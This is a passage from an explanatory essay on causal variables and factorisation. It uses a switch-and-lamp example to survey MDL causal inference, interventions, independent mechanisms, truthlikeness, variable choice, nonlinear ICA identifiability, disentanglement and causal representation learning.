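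In the room, the description that begins with the switch needs only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.9. The description that begins with the lamp needs three: how often the lamp is on (0.58), and how often the switch is up when the lamp is on (0.93) or off (0.14). But the lamp is equally reliable in both switch positions, and knowing this lets us calculate the first number from the other two. Describing the three numbers separately doesn't use this connection, so it takes 30 bits instead of 20, and the postulate favours switch → lamp.

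The result depends on the lamp being equally reliable in both switch positions. If it were on 90% of the time with the switch up and 20% with the switch down, both orders would need three numbers, so counting them would favour neither. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) notes two practical obstacles: no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and researchers have limited data instead of the true distribution. Methods such as the one in *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (2017) therefore use computable measures of length. The 2009 paper reports the objection that nobody can ever determine a joint distribution completely, which makes it hard to give the postulate empirical content.

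Under the postulate, the shortest description splits into parts that share no information. This goes beyond the compression view, because a distribution could have a short description that does not split in this way.

### Predicting interventions

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if d-separation gives the same independences in both. The same distributions then factorise along both graphs, so we can't choose between them from observations without a further assumption, such as the postulate about description length. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose parents aren't linked to each other. In the student network, for example, reversing the arrow from intelligence to SAT score gives an equivalent graph. Reversing the arrow from grade to letter doesn't, because letter and difficulty would then both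 point to grade and form a new collider.

Switch → lamp and lamp → switch are Markov equivalent, since neither graph implies any independence. But they make different predictions about what happens if someone sets a variable from outside. In Pearl's causal reading of a network, every variable that nobody intervenes on keeps its probabilities given its parents (Dawid, 2020, *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*). To predict what happens if someone connects the lamp to a battery, we delete the lamp's probability table, fix its value at *on* and keep the switch's table.

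| What happens | Quantity | Switch → lamp | Lamp → switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees that the lamp is on | Probability that the switch is up | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Someone forces the lamp on | Probability that the switch is up | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Someone sees that the switch is up | Probability that the lamp is on | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Someone forces the switch up | Probability that the lamp is on | 0.90 | 0.58 |

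If the switch controls the lamp, forcing the lamp on with the battery has no effect on the switch, which is still up with its usual probability of 0.60. If the lamp controls the switch, perhaps through a motor that responds to light, forcing the lamp on raises the probability that the switch is up to 0.93.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same difference with umbrellas. Seeing people with open umbrellas suggests that it is raining, but closing the umbrellas doesn't stop the rain. The paper ranks models by the questions they can answer. A statistical model predicts new observations only while conditions stay the same. A causal graph also predicts the effects of interventions. A structural causal model, which calculates each variable from its parents and a random term, can also answer counterfactual questions about what would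 have happened if something had been different.

Models that agree about interventions can still disagree about counterfactuals. Consider two models that agree on the joint distribution of the switch and the lamp, and on what happens when someone sets the switch. Suppose the switch is up and the lamp is on, and we want to know whether the lamp would have been on if the switch had been down. If agreement represents the condition of the wiring, the wiring must be sound, so the answer is certainly no. If separate random factors determine what the lamp does in each switch position, the lamp would have been on with probability 0.1.

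Dawid sets such extra structure aside because data can't identify it and it has no consequences for decisions. Both claims are true if the random terms are redrawn each time. If they persist, an experimenter can wait until the switch is up and the lamp is on, and then move the switch down. Under the wiring model the lamp should always go off, but under the other model it should stay on 10% of the time. Dawid could reply that this is an ordinary prediction about what happens next and doesn't require counterfactuals.

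### Stability when circumstances change

A distribution can also change without anyone setting a variable directly. Suppose new tenants leave the switch up only 20% of the time, but the lamp and wiring stay the same. The probabilities become 0.18 for (up, on), 0.02 for (up, off), 0.08 for (down, on) and 0.72 for (down, off).

| Network | Probability | Old tenants | New tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
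| Switch → lamp | Switch up | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Switch → lamp | Lamp on if switch up | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Switch → lamp | Lamp on if switch down | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lamp → switch | Lamp on | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Lamp → switch | Switch up if lamp on | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Lamp → switch | Switch up if lamp off | 0.14 | 0.03 |

An agent whose model has the arrow from switch to lamp has to relearn one number, which takes about 64 observations to estimate with a standard error of five percentage points. If the arrow instead runs from lamp to switch, all three numbers change. Estimating each of them that precisely takes about 330 observations, mainly because the lamp is now on only about a quarter of the time.

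This example illustrates the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. The model represents this process by the variable's probabilities given its parents. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) attributes the principle to Schölkopf and colleagues and explains that intervening on one mechanism doesn't change the others, and that knowing one provides no information about the others. In the room, lamp → switch satisfies neither condition. A change in the tenants' habits alters both of its tables, and the table for the switch is enough to calculate how often the lamp is on. The postulate about description length penalised this second failure.

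The related sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues infer that an agent in a new environment may need to adapt only a few modules of a causal model, and so should need fewer examples. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) points out that with a non-causal factorisation, the whole learned model needs adjusting.

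The hypothesis can also help to find the direction of an arrow. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores a graph by how many of its conditional distributions change between each pair of environments. For the two sets of tenants, switch → lamp scores 1 because only the switch's distribution changes, while lamp → switch scores 2. The lower score identifies the causal direction. If the new tenants had also fitted a less reliable bulb, both graphs would score 2 and the scores could not identify the direction.

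In the network lamp → switch, a change could alter how often the lamp is on without affecting the switch's table, but only if several things changed together. For the lamp to be on 30% of the time with that table unchanged, the switch would have to be up 38% of the time, and the lamp would have to be on 74% of the time with the switch up and 3% with it down. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) calls such a coincidence contrived tuning and discusses the independence of mechanisms in terms of elementary and complex actions. Moving the switch is one elementary action and replacing the bulb is another, and only a carefully matched combination of the two would imitate a change in the lamp's distribution alone.

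So the principle depends on which actions and changes are elementary, and the joint distribution doesn't contain that information. The principle is also a hypothesis about the world that can fail. If the matched change were the only one that ever occurred, the stable network would be lamp → switch.

### Counting differences between states

Variables also let us count the respects in which two states differ. If the variables are switch and lamp, (up, on) differs from (down, on) in one respect and from (down, off) in two. If they are switch and agreement, (up, on) differs from (down, on) in two respects and from (down, off) in one. These counts matter, for example, in some proposed measures of an agent's side effects, which count the variables the agent changes.

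In 1974, the philosopher David Miller used this dependence on variables to criticise theories of truthlikeness, which try to define how close a false theory is to the truth. Karl Popper and others wanted such a definition so that they could describe science as progressing through a series of false theories. A natural way to measure closeness to the truth is to count a theory's errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on truthlikeness presents Miller's objection with an example about the weather.

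Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A gets only the temperature wrong, theory B gets the temperature and rain wrong, and theory C gets all three wrong. We define two new conditions. The weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. "Hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" together describe the same eight kinds of weather as "hot", "rainy" and "windy".

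| Theory | Hot, rainy, windy | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| A | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| B | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| C | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

Theory A is closer to the truth than C in the original vocabulary but further from it in the new one. We can't reject the new words just because we defined them from the old ones, since we can also define the old words from the new ones. "Rainy" means that the weather is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither, and "windy" means that it is either both hot and Arizonan or neither. Both sets of variables factorise the state space.

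One reply is that some variables are more natural than others. On this view, "rainy" picks out a real property and "Minnesotan" doesn't. The philosopher David Armstrong thought mature science would reveal which properties are real. The encyclopedia considers the objection that we could never estimate how close theories are to the truth without already knowing which properties are real. For example, if we learn only that it is rainy, A must have fewer errors than B in the original vocabulary, but B may have fewer in the new one.

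The objection would fail if we had evidence about which properties are real, and the encyclopedia suggests that the role of properties in causal relations might provide that evidence. We could then use the stability of mechanisms to help choose between the vocabularies. A cold front that changes the temperature without affecting the rain or wind changes one variable in the original vocabulary and all three in the new one. If hot, rainy and windy always switched together, that change would affect all three variables in the original vocabulary but only "hot" in the new one. We would need to observe the weather to find out which kind of change is more common.

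Another reply, from Pavel Tichý and Graham Oddie, is that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities. A space of possibilities has a geometry, in which two points are adjacent if they differ in one condition. The truth and theory A are adjacent in the original space but not in the new one, so the two spaces can't contain the same points. *Verisimilitude vindicated* develops this approach by making closeness to the truth relative to a system of concepts.

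The reply conflicts with the idea that a set of states comes first and the variables are partitions of it. If Tichý and Oddie are right, changing the factorisation changes the states. A state's similarity to other states is then part of what makes it the state it is, so an unlabelled list of states leaves out information about similarity, even setting aside dependence and causes.

The encyclopedia points out an awkward consequence. Two groups of researchers with different vocabularies could study the same weather and reach corresponding conclusions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. To avoid this, a realist has to maintain that some vocabularies are better. Peter Gärdenfors proposes that natural properties occupy convex regions of a space, with no gaps between their members, but this doesn't settle which vocabulary is better here. "Minnesotan" has a gap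 in the original space, because dry heat lies between wet heat and dry cold, but "rainy" has a gap in the new space for the same reason.

### A larger joint distribution

A sceptic can accept that arrows help to predict interventions but still deny that they add anything to probability. The difference between observing a variable's value and forcing it may just mean that the original distribution covered too few variables. Dawid's approach adds the missing variables as regime indicators, which record whether someone has intervened on a variable and what value they chose.

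In the room, a regime indicator for the lamp has three values: *leave alone*, *force on* and *force off*. If the switch controls the lamp, the graph is regime → lamp ← switch, which has a collider, and the switch is independent of the regime and up with probability 0.60 in all three. If the lamp controls the switch, the graph is the chain regime → lamp → switch, and the switch is up with probability 0.60, 0.93 and 0.14 in the three regimes, but is independent of the regime once we know whether the lamp is on. The two graphs are no longer Markov equivalent, so the two causal directions now imply different independences.

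The same method applies to stability. A variable that records which tenants live in the room has an arrow to the switch but none to the lamp. Saying that the lamp's mechanism stays the same when the tenants change then means only that the lamp is independent of the tenants given the switch.

Dawid holds that the arrows in such a graph have no causal meaning beyond these independences. In one of his graphs, an arrow runs from an instrument (a variable that helps to estimate the effect of a treatment) to the treatment. The graph would be equally correct if the instrument didn't influence the treatment and the two merely shared a cause. On his account, someone deciding whether to take aspirin needs only the distributions of how long the headache will last with aspirin and without it. If a larger set of probabilities contains everything that matters for such decisions, the arrows are just a convenient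 notation for it.

Regime indicators are not random variables in Dawid's framework. The agent chooses their values, so they have no probabilities, and the model is a family of distributions instead of a single joint distribution. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) develops a theory of independence that covers both random and non-random variables. For one proof, Dawid treats the regime indicators as if they were random and independent of one another. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that this "fictitious" independence doesn't fit his framework, but finds that his conclusions are still correct. The fact that regime indicators are not random therefore does little to weaken the sceptic's case.

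The larger problem is where the additional probabilities come from. Someone who has only watched the room has data for the regime *leave alone* and none for the other two. To get probabilities for those two, they have to assume that certain probabilities stay the same across regimes. Dawid himself emphasises that such assumptions are strong and need justification in each application.

The gap grows quickly with the number of variables. If an agent can leave each of 20 binary variables alone or force it to either value, there are 3²⁰ regimes, or about 3.5 billion, each with its own distribution over about a million states. A causal network with at most three parents per variable generates all of these distributions from at most 143 probabilities, because forcing a variable replaces only that variable's table. The network compresses the whole family of distributions, and it can do so only because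 each mechanism stays the same in regimes that don't target it.

To use the larger space, we must also know which variables are regime indicators. The room has four possible states when nobody interferes, two when someone forces the lamp on and two when someone forces it off. An unlabelled list of eight probabilities wouldn't show which states involve an intervention. Even if we named a third variable alongside switch and lamp, we couldn't tell from its probabilities whether its values were actions or, say, kinds of weather. Dawid takes manipulation from outside as an undefined starting point.

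Finally, every regime indicator needs a variable to act on. "Force the lamp on" assumes that an agent can set the lamp separately from the rest of the room. An agent whose variables were switch and agreement would instead have regimes for moving the switch and repairing the wiring. Dawid's reply is a good argument against the view that arrows mean something beyond the probabilities in every regime, but it doesn't remove the need to choose variables, because the regimes depend on that choice.

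### Criteria for choosing variables

Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, discusses a proposal that the philosopher James Woodward made in 2016. Woodward treats the choice of variables as a matter of means and ends. For the goal of causal explanation, he recommends variables that

- are well-defined targets for interventions
- have unambiguous effects on other variables when someone manipulates them
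- can in principle be manipulated whatever values the other variables have
- satisfy the causal Markov condition, so that direct causes screen off more distant ones
- allow relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible
- take part in relationships that stay stable when background conditions change
- give a graph that accurately shows what depends causally on what.

The requirement that variables can be manipulated separately resembles the definition of a factorisation, in which every combination of values must be possible. It also shows that the variable "agreement" is ambiguous. If agreement means that the lamp matches the switch, no intervention can produce a lit lamp, a lowered switch and agreement. If it means that the wiring is sound, a battery can light the lamp while the switch is down and the wiring stays sound. A causal model can therefore include wiring alongside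 switch and lamp, but not agreement in the literal sense.

Total cholesterol is a common example of a variable that fails the first two criteria. It is the sum of several components, including LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* describes a hypothetical case in which studies that changed people's cholesterol through diet gave inconsistent results, and attributes the inconsistency to this choice of variable. Suppose each unit of LDL adds 2 to a risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. Raising total cholesterol by 10 units could change the score by anything from +20 to −10, depending on which component increases. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* notes that this kind of ambiguity would remain even without hidden common causes or random error.

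The lamp has the same problem in a model whose primitive variables are switch and wiring, with no battery variable. To make sure the lamp is on, someone could adjust the wiring and leave the switch alone, and the switch would then be up with probability 0.60. If they moved the switch and left the wiring alone, it would be up with probability 0.90. "Turn the lamp on" doesn't specify which of these interventions is meant. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that ill-defined variables can also lead standard causal search methods to mistaken conclusions, and proposes detecting them by representing the data in terms of independent components.

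These criteria don't always select a single set of variables. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets can describe one causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is uniquely correct. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to general linear models and examines how far possible interventions or a preference for simplicity can help to choose between such sets. The variables that suit the room also depend on which actions are available.

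If more than one choice of variables remains acceptable, causal claims may depend on that choice too. "The switch causes the lamp to be on" can't be stated in a model whose only variables are switch and agreement. Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables and later removed this relativity from his most general definition. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version. Once we have chosen the variables, the behaviour of the room still determines which causal claims are true, so this relativity doesn't make them arbitrary.

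Rice accepts Woodward's criteria for causal models but argues that they don't help scientists who build models for other purposes. Rice is also sceptical of choosing variables because they are natural. In one version of this approach, the natural variables are the properties in a final theory of physics, which nobody has. Robert Batterman instead uses a theorem about many-particle systems to argue that certain quantities between the atomic and everyday scales are natural, but few sciences have such a theorem.

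Rice argues that measurements, data and mathematical techniques limit which variables scientists can use in practice. The variables in a successful model may therefore be the most natural ones available to its builders without being the most natural ones possible.

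## Recovering the variables from data

Criteria such as Woodward's help someone choose among variables they can already name. A learner that starts from camera images of a room has only pixel values, each of which depends on the switch, the lamp and much else. The usual model of this problem is x = f(s), where x is the observation, s is a list of unknown variables (often called sources) and f is an unknown mixing function. The learner has to work out s from many values of x.

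The learner can't recover s exactly, because the images don't determine the order of the variables or their units. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the simplest version of the usual target, in which each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable. An invertible function only relabels the values, so the learner has to find the right partitions.

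A model is identifiable if any two versions of it that produce the same distribution of observations are the same up to this kind of relabelling. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model that isn't identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution and prints *heads* if the number is at least zero, and *tails* otherwise. The probability of heads depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation, so no amount of data can determine the mean. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, as does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20.

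### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are independent. In its linear form, each observation is a weighted sum of the sources, as when microphones at a party each pick up several voices.

Linear ICA fails if the sources are Gaussian (normally distributed). Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, and they don't contain enough information to recover the mixing weights. With 20 voices and 20 microphones, the learner has only 210 variances and covariances to find 400 mixing weights. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same when rotated. Their sum and difference are also independent, so the learner can't tell them from the original sources.

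A learner can detect the rotation when the sources are not Gaussian. Suppose two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, but whenever the sum is 2, the difference is 0. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, so a learner looking for independent variables can reject them. More generally, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the learner can search for the weighted sums of its observations that are furthest from Gaussian. If the mixing is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, linear ICA recovers the sources up to their order and scale.

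### Why independence is not enough

When f can be any smooth invertible function, independence no longer identifies the sources, because a known construction turns almost any continuous distribution into independent variables. Georges Darmois published its essentials in 1952, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it in 1999.

Take people's heights and weights, which are correlated. Keep height as the first variable. For the second, replace each person's weight with the proportion of people of the same height who weigh less:

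g(h, w) = P(weight < w | height = h).

Someone who weighs more than 70% of people of their height gets the value 0.7. Among people of any given height, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the new variable is independent of height. Height and the new variable together still determine the person's weight. With more than two variables, we replace each one in turn with its rank among cases that match on all the earlier variables.

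The result depends on which variable we start with. If we start with weight, the second variable is the proportion of people of the same weight who are shorter. We could also start with the sum of height and weight, or with many other functions of the two. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that any of these functions could count as an independent component. Knowing the distributions of the true sources doesn't help, because we can rescale the new variables to match them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) adds that the construction produces independent variables even if the true sources are dependent.

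A second construction starts from the correct sources and mixes them. Given two independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1, it converts each to a standard Gaussian, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and converts the results back. Source values of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, become 0.82 and 0.82. The new variables are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both sources.

In the finite case, with the room's original probabilities, switch and agreement were the only independent pair of variables that factorised the four states, so Garrabrant could use independence as evidence about which variables are primitive. A continuous state space has infinitely many such pairs, so we can't choose one by independence alone.

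### Disentanglement

Machine learning researchers have pursued a similar goal under the name disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if a change in one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour, changes only one part of the representation. Many methods are based on the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses an image into a short list of numbers while the other reconstructs the image from them. These methods add a penalty that pushes the numbers towards independence.

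In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that unsupervised methods can't, in general, recover the right variables without further assumptions. For any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many invertible functions mix all the variables but leave their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose a method has found the right variables for a set of images. We can apply one of these functions to the variables, then undo it as the first step in generating each image. The resulting model produces the same distribution of images, but each of its variables depends on all the original ones. The images alone therefore provide no evidence for either model over the other.

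The theorem leaves open whether particular networks favour the right variables on realistic data. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets for which they knew the true factors. They used six methods, six strengths of the penalty and 50 random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as a network's initial weights.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a bad penalty strength and a good seed scored higher than one with a good penalty strength and a bad seed. Researchers could not consistently identify the good runs without knowing the true factors, even using unsupervised scores such as the reconstruction error. Settings also transferred poorly between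 data sets. The settings that scored best on one data set did at least as well on another as a randomly chosen model only 59.3% of the time. When the measure of disentanglement also changed, the figure fell to 54.9%, little better than chance.

Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models were well disentangled. They used the same network architecture throughout, so the experiments don't show how much a different architecture would help.

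### Comparing environments

Data from different circumstances can provide the missing information. Suppose a learner has four images of the room, A to D, and doesn't know what they show. It knows how often each image occurred under the old tenants and under the new ones, who leave the switch up only 20% of the time. It also has records from a period when the old tenants lived there but the wiring was worse, so the lamp matched the switch only 70% of the time.

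| Image | Original probability | New tenants | Ratio to original | Worse wiring | Ratio to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 3 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.12 | 3 |
| D | 0.36 | 0.72 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The ratios for the new tenants separate A and B, the images with the switch up, from C and D, so the learner has recovered the switch. The ratios for the worse wiring pair A with D and B with C, which groups the images by agreement.

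The same comparison works for continuous sources if f is the same in every environment. The density of images near x depends on both f and the sources, but f cancels when the learner divides the density in one environment by the density in another. For example, suppose two independent Gaussian sources have mean 0 and variance 1 in one environment, and the first source has variance 4 in a second environment. The logarithm of the second density divided by the first is 0.375 × s₁² − 0.69. The learner can therefore calculate s₁² from the images however complicated f is, but this comparison doesn't reveal the sign of s₁.

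If several sources change at once, each comparison gives a weighted sum of such terms. The learner then needs more environments than sources to separate them. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that

- the learner observes an extra variable, such as the time or a class label
- the sources are independent given this variable
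- each source's distribution belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians, with parameters that depend on the extra variable
- f is one-to-one.

The learner then recovers a function of each source, up to a linear mixture of these functions. Often the mixture only changes their order, but it may do more if only the means of the sources vary. Khemakhem and colleagues show that without the extra variable, no model of this type is identifiable, whether or not its latent variables are independent.

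The order of observations in time can also help. If two sources are independent, the present value of one is independent of every past value of the other, which gives the learner many more conditions to check. In 2017, Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved that sources can be identified, up to their order and an increasing or decreasing function of each, if they depend enough on their own past and their distributions are far enough from Gaussian. *TRACE* (2026) proves a similar result for latent variables whose next values depend on one another's current values, if these dynamics vary enough between domains.

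All these methods assume that some things change while others stay the same. If someone had moved the camera when the new tenants arrived, f would no longer cancel from the ratios. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, notes that environments can identify a representation only if the model restricts which aspects of the mechanisms and the mixing may change. One of the results it covers also needs a reference condition in which the latent variables do not influence one another.

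### Interventions

The sources in ICA are independent, but people are often interested in variables that affect one another, as the switch affects the lamp. Causal representation learning tries to recover such variables and sometimes also which ones affect which.

In the example above, the learner recovered the switch and agreement but not the lamp. Suppose someone connects the lamp to a battery that lights it 70% of the time, whatever the position of the switch. Images A to D then have probabilities 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. The lamp is now independent of the switch, since 0.42 = 0.6 × 0.7. Agreement isn't, because the lamp agrees with the switch 54% of the time and 0.6 × 0.54 is 0.324, not 0.42. The battery is a perfect intervention, one that cuts a variable off from its usual causes. A learner given this information can identify the lamp as the variable that has become independent of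 the switch.

Worse wiring is an imperfect intervention because it changes how the lamp responds to the switch but leaves the lamp dependent on it. From such interventions, a learner can often recover a variable only in a mixture with its parents, as it recovered agreement instead of the lamp. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reports such a result for linear mixing, where at least one intervention on each variable is enough to recover the variables up to mixing with their parents.

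*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises the results for perfect interventions. If the latent variables affect one another linearly and the mixing is linear, one intervention per variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to recover them. A later result allows nonlinear mixing if the latent variables form a linear model with Gaussian noise, and the learner doesn't need to know which variable each intervention targeted. Another result uses pairs of observations from before and after a random, unknown intervention.

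Like Dawid's regime indicators, these interventions presuppose a choice of variables. A learner will recover switch and agreement as its variables if experimenters move the switch and repair the wiring, but switch and lamp if they move the switch and override the lamp.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers latent variables without interventions on single variables. The environments can change in more general ways, and the mixing can take almost any form, but each latent variable must be a function of its parents plus independent noise. The method recovers the whole latent graph, and each variable up to mixing with its "surrounding parents", which are the parents that also point to all of that variable's children. For example, if a dimmer controls a lamp's brightness and brightness affects nothing else, the dimmer is a surrounding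 parent of brightness because brightness has no children. The method may then return either the brightness itself or its difference from the level the dimmer should give, which is a continuous version of agreement between the dimmer and the lamp.

A learner can recover the causal structure among the variables without recovering the variables themselves. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) treats recovering the structure as the weaker goal and notes that recovering the variables tends to require stronger and less realistic assumptions.

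### Several views of one scene

A learner can also compare different sensors that record the same scene. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a method by Yao and colleagues that looks for the latent variables the sensors share. It assumes that each sensor's data are a smooth, invertible function of some of the latent variables. The latent variables can depend on one another and have almost any smooth distribution.

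Suppose one camera shows a dimmer and a lamp, and another shows the lamp and a window blind. Only the lamp appears in both, so the learner can recover its brightness. If both cameras show the dimmer and the lamp, the learner can recover the two only as a block. It can recover the information they carry together, but it can't distinguish them from any other pair of variables that carries the same information. Which variables the learner can separate therefore depends on the placement of the cameras.

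### Restrictions on the mixing

Another option is to restrict f, but too strict a limit leaves little to study. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if a smooth f preserves all small distances and angles, it can only rotate, reflect or shift the data. Gresele and colleagues propose the weaker condition that small changes to different sources move the observation in perpendicular directions. This holds, for example, when the sources are a ship's distance and bearing from a lighthouse and the observation is the ship's position. A change in distance moves the ship directly towards or away from the lighthouse, and a change in bearing moves it sideways.

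Gresele and colleagues justify the condition by extending the principle of independent causal mechanisms to the mixing. At a party, the speakers don't choose their positions to suit the microphones or one another, so their influences on the recording shouldn't be finely tuned to each other. The condition rules out a large class of counterexamples, including typical cases of the two constructions above, but this is not a general proof that the sources are identifiable.

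Researchers can also assume that each observed quantity depends on only a few latent variables. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) combines this sparse measurement graph with discrete latent variables, like the switch and lamp. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) instead requires enough diversity across classes of observations. It needs no assumptions about the type of concept or the form of the functions. When the classes aren't diverse enough to identify every concept, comparing some of the classes can still identify a few.

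*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) recovers only selected concepts, each a linear function of an underlying representation. The learner receives a general data set and others filtered by concept, such as one containing only images of dark red objects. Under mild assumptions, *n* + 2 data sets are enough to recover *n* one-dimensional concepts. For five concepts in a representation with 1,000 dimensions, that is 7 data sets, where most earlier guarantees would need about 1,000. However, the person who filters the data chooses in advance which concepts the learner will find.

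### A test on a real system

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' own assumptions. Gamella and colleagues instead used a physical system, a light tunnel from *The Causal Chambers* (2024). The tunnel contains a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. Its five inputs are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set these inputs, so they know the true values a method should recover. An ordinary network trained on the true values could predict all five inputs from new images, so the images contain enough information to recover them.

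Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, one based on interventions, one on several views and one on time series. None consistently recovered the inputs. The interventional method received 60,000 real images, 10,000 from each environment, with inputs that followed the linear causal model it assumes. It scored 0.285 for recovering the variables, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.891 on images from a deterministic simulation of the same tunnel. With the real images, it also returned very different causal graphs in each of five runs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the lower score to noise from flickering light and imperfect sensors, because the method assumes that the inputs determine the image exactly.

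The multiview method failed to separate the angles of the two filters, even when one view contained an almost perfect measurement of the second angle. Most of the methods performed poorly on the simulated data too, so noise can't be the only problem.

The experimenters chose how the inputs depended on one another, so the test provides little evidence about assumptions on latent causal structure. It also covers only one method of each type, selected partly because the code was available. But the tunnel is much simpler than most scenes, and Gamella and colleagues expect a method that fails on it to fail on harder ones. Identifiability theorems generally describe what a learner could find with unlimited data. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* addresses finite, noisy samples, but it assumes the causal graph and the intervention targets are known.

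### Variables as the targets of transformations

Irina Higgins and colleagues propose a different criterion in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They define the variables by how the world can change, without using probabilities. Their definition starts with a group of transformations of the world's state. A group is a set of reversible transformations that includes doing nothing and every combination of its members. Suppose the group divides into subgroups that act separately. A representation is disentangled if

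- every transformation of the world has a counterpart that acts on the representation
- transforming the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing it and then applying the counterpart
- the representation divides into parts, each of which only one subgroup changes.

*Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of an object that can move and change size. One subgroup of these transformations affects only position and another only size, so the representation has separate parts for position and size. A part can have several dimensions. The result of turning an object about two axes depends on the order of the turns, and the group of rotations in three dimensions can't be split into separate subgroups, so orientation remains a single variable.

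Suppose an agent can move the room's switch or reverse the wiring. Moving the switch also changes the lamp, because the wiring stays the same.

| Transformation | Switch | Lamp | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the switch | changes | changes | stays the same |
| Reverse the wiring | stays the same | changes | changes |
| Do both | changes | stays the same | changes |

Moving the switch, reversing the wiring, doing both and doing nothing form a group, and any two of the first three generate it. If the basic transformations are moving the switch and reversing the wiring, the variables are switch and agreement. If they are reversing the wiring and doing both, the variables are switch and lamp. If they are moving the switch and doing both, the variables are lamp and agreement. The same states and group therefore give all three factorisations, depending on how we divide the group. *Quantifying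 and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) therefore defines disentanglement relative to a given division.

This raises the question of whether an agent's ontology depends on what it can do. The definition refers to transformations of the world, which need not be the agent's own actions, since another person or the wind can also change an object's position. But *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that a learner has to interact with its surroundings to learn such representations. Separate still images don't show which transformation leads from one to another. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) notes that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet proposed a practical method for learning them.

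The agent's abilities can also affect how it divides the group. An agent with one control for the switch and another for the wiring has a reason to treat flipping the switch and reversing the wiring as the basic transformations. If its controls were instead "reverse the wiring" and "do both", it would have the same reason to choose switch and lamp as its variables. Both agents could reach the same states and perform the same transformations, but in a different number of steps.

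Many ordinary actions don't belong to a group because they aren't reversible. After "set the switch up", for example, the state no longer shows where the switch was. Hartmanis and Stearns's theory of machines covers such actions, but its variables also depend on the available actions.

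## Whether trained networks factor their state

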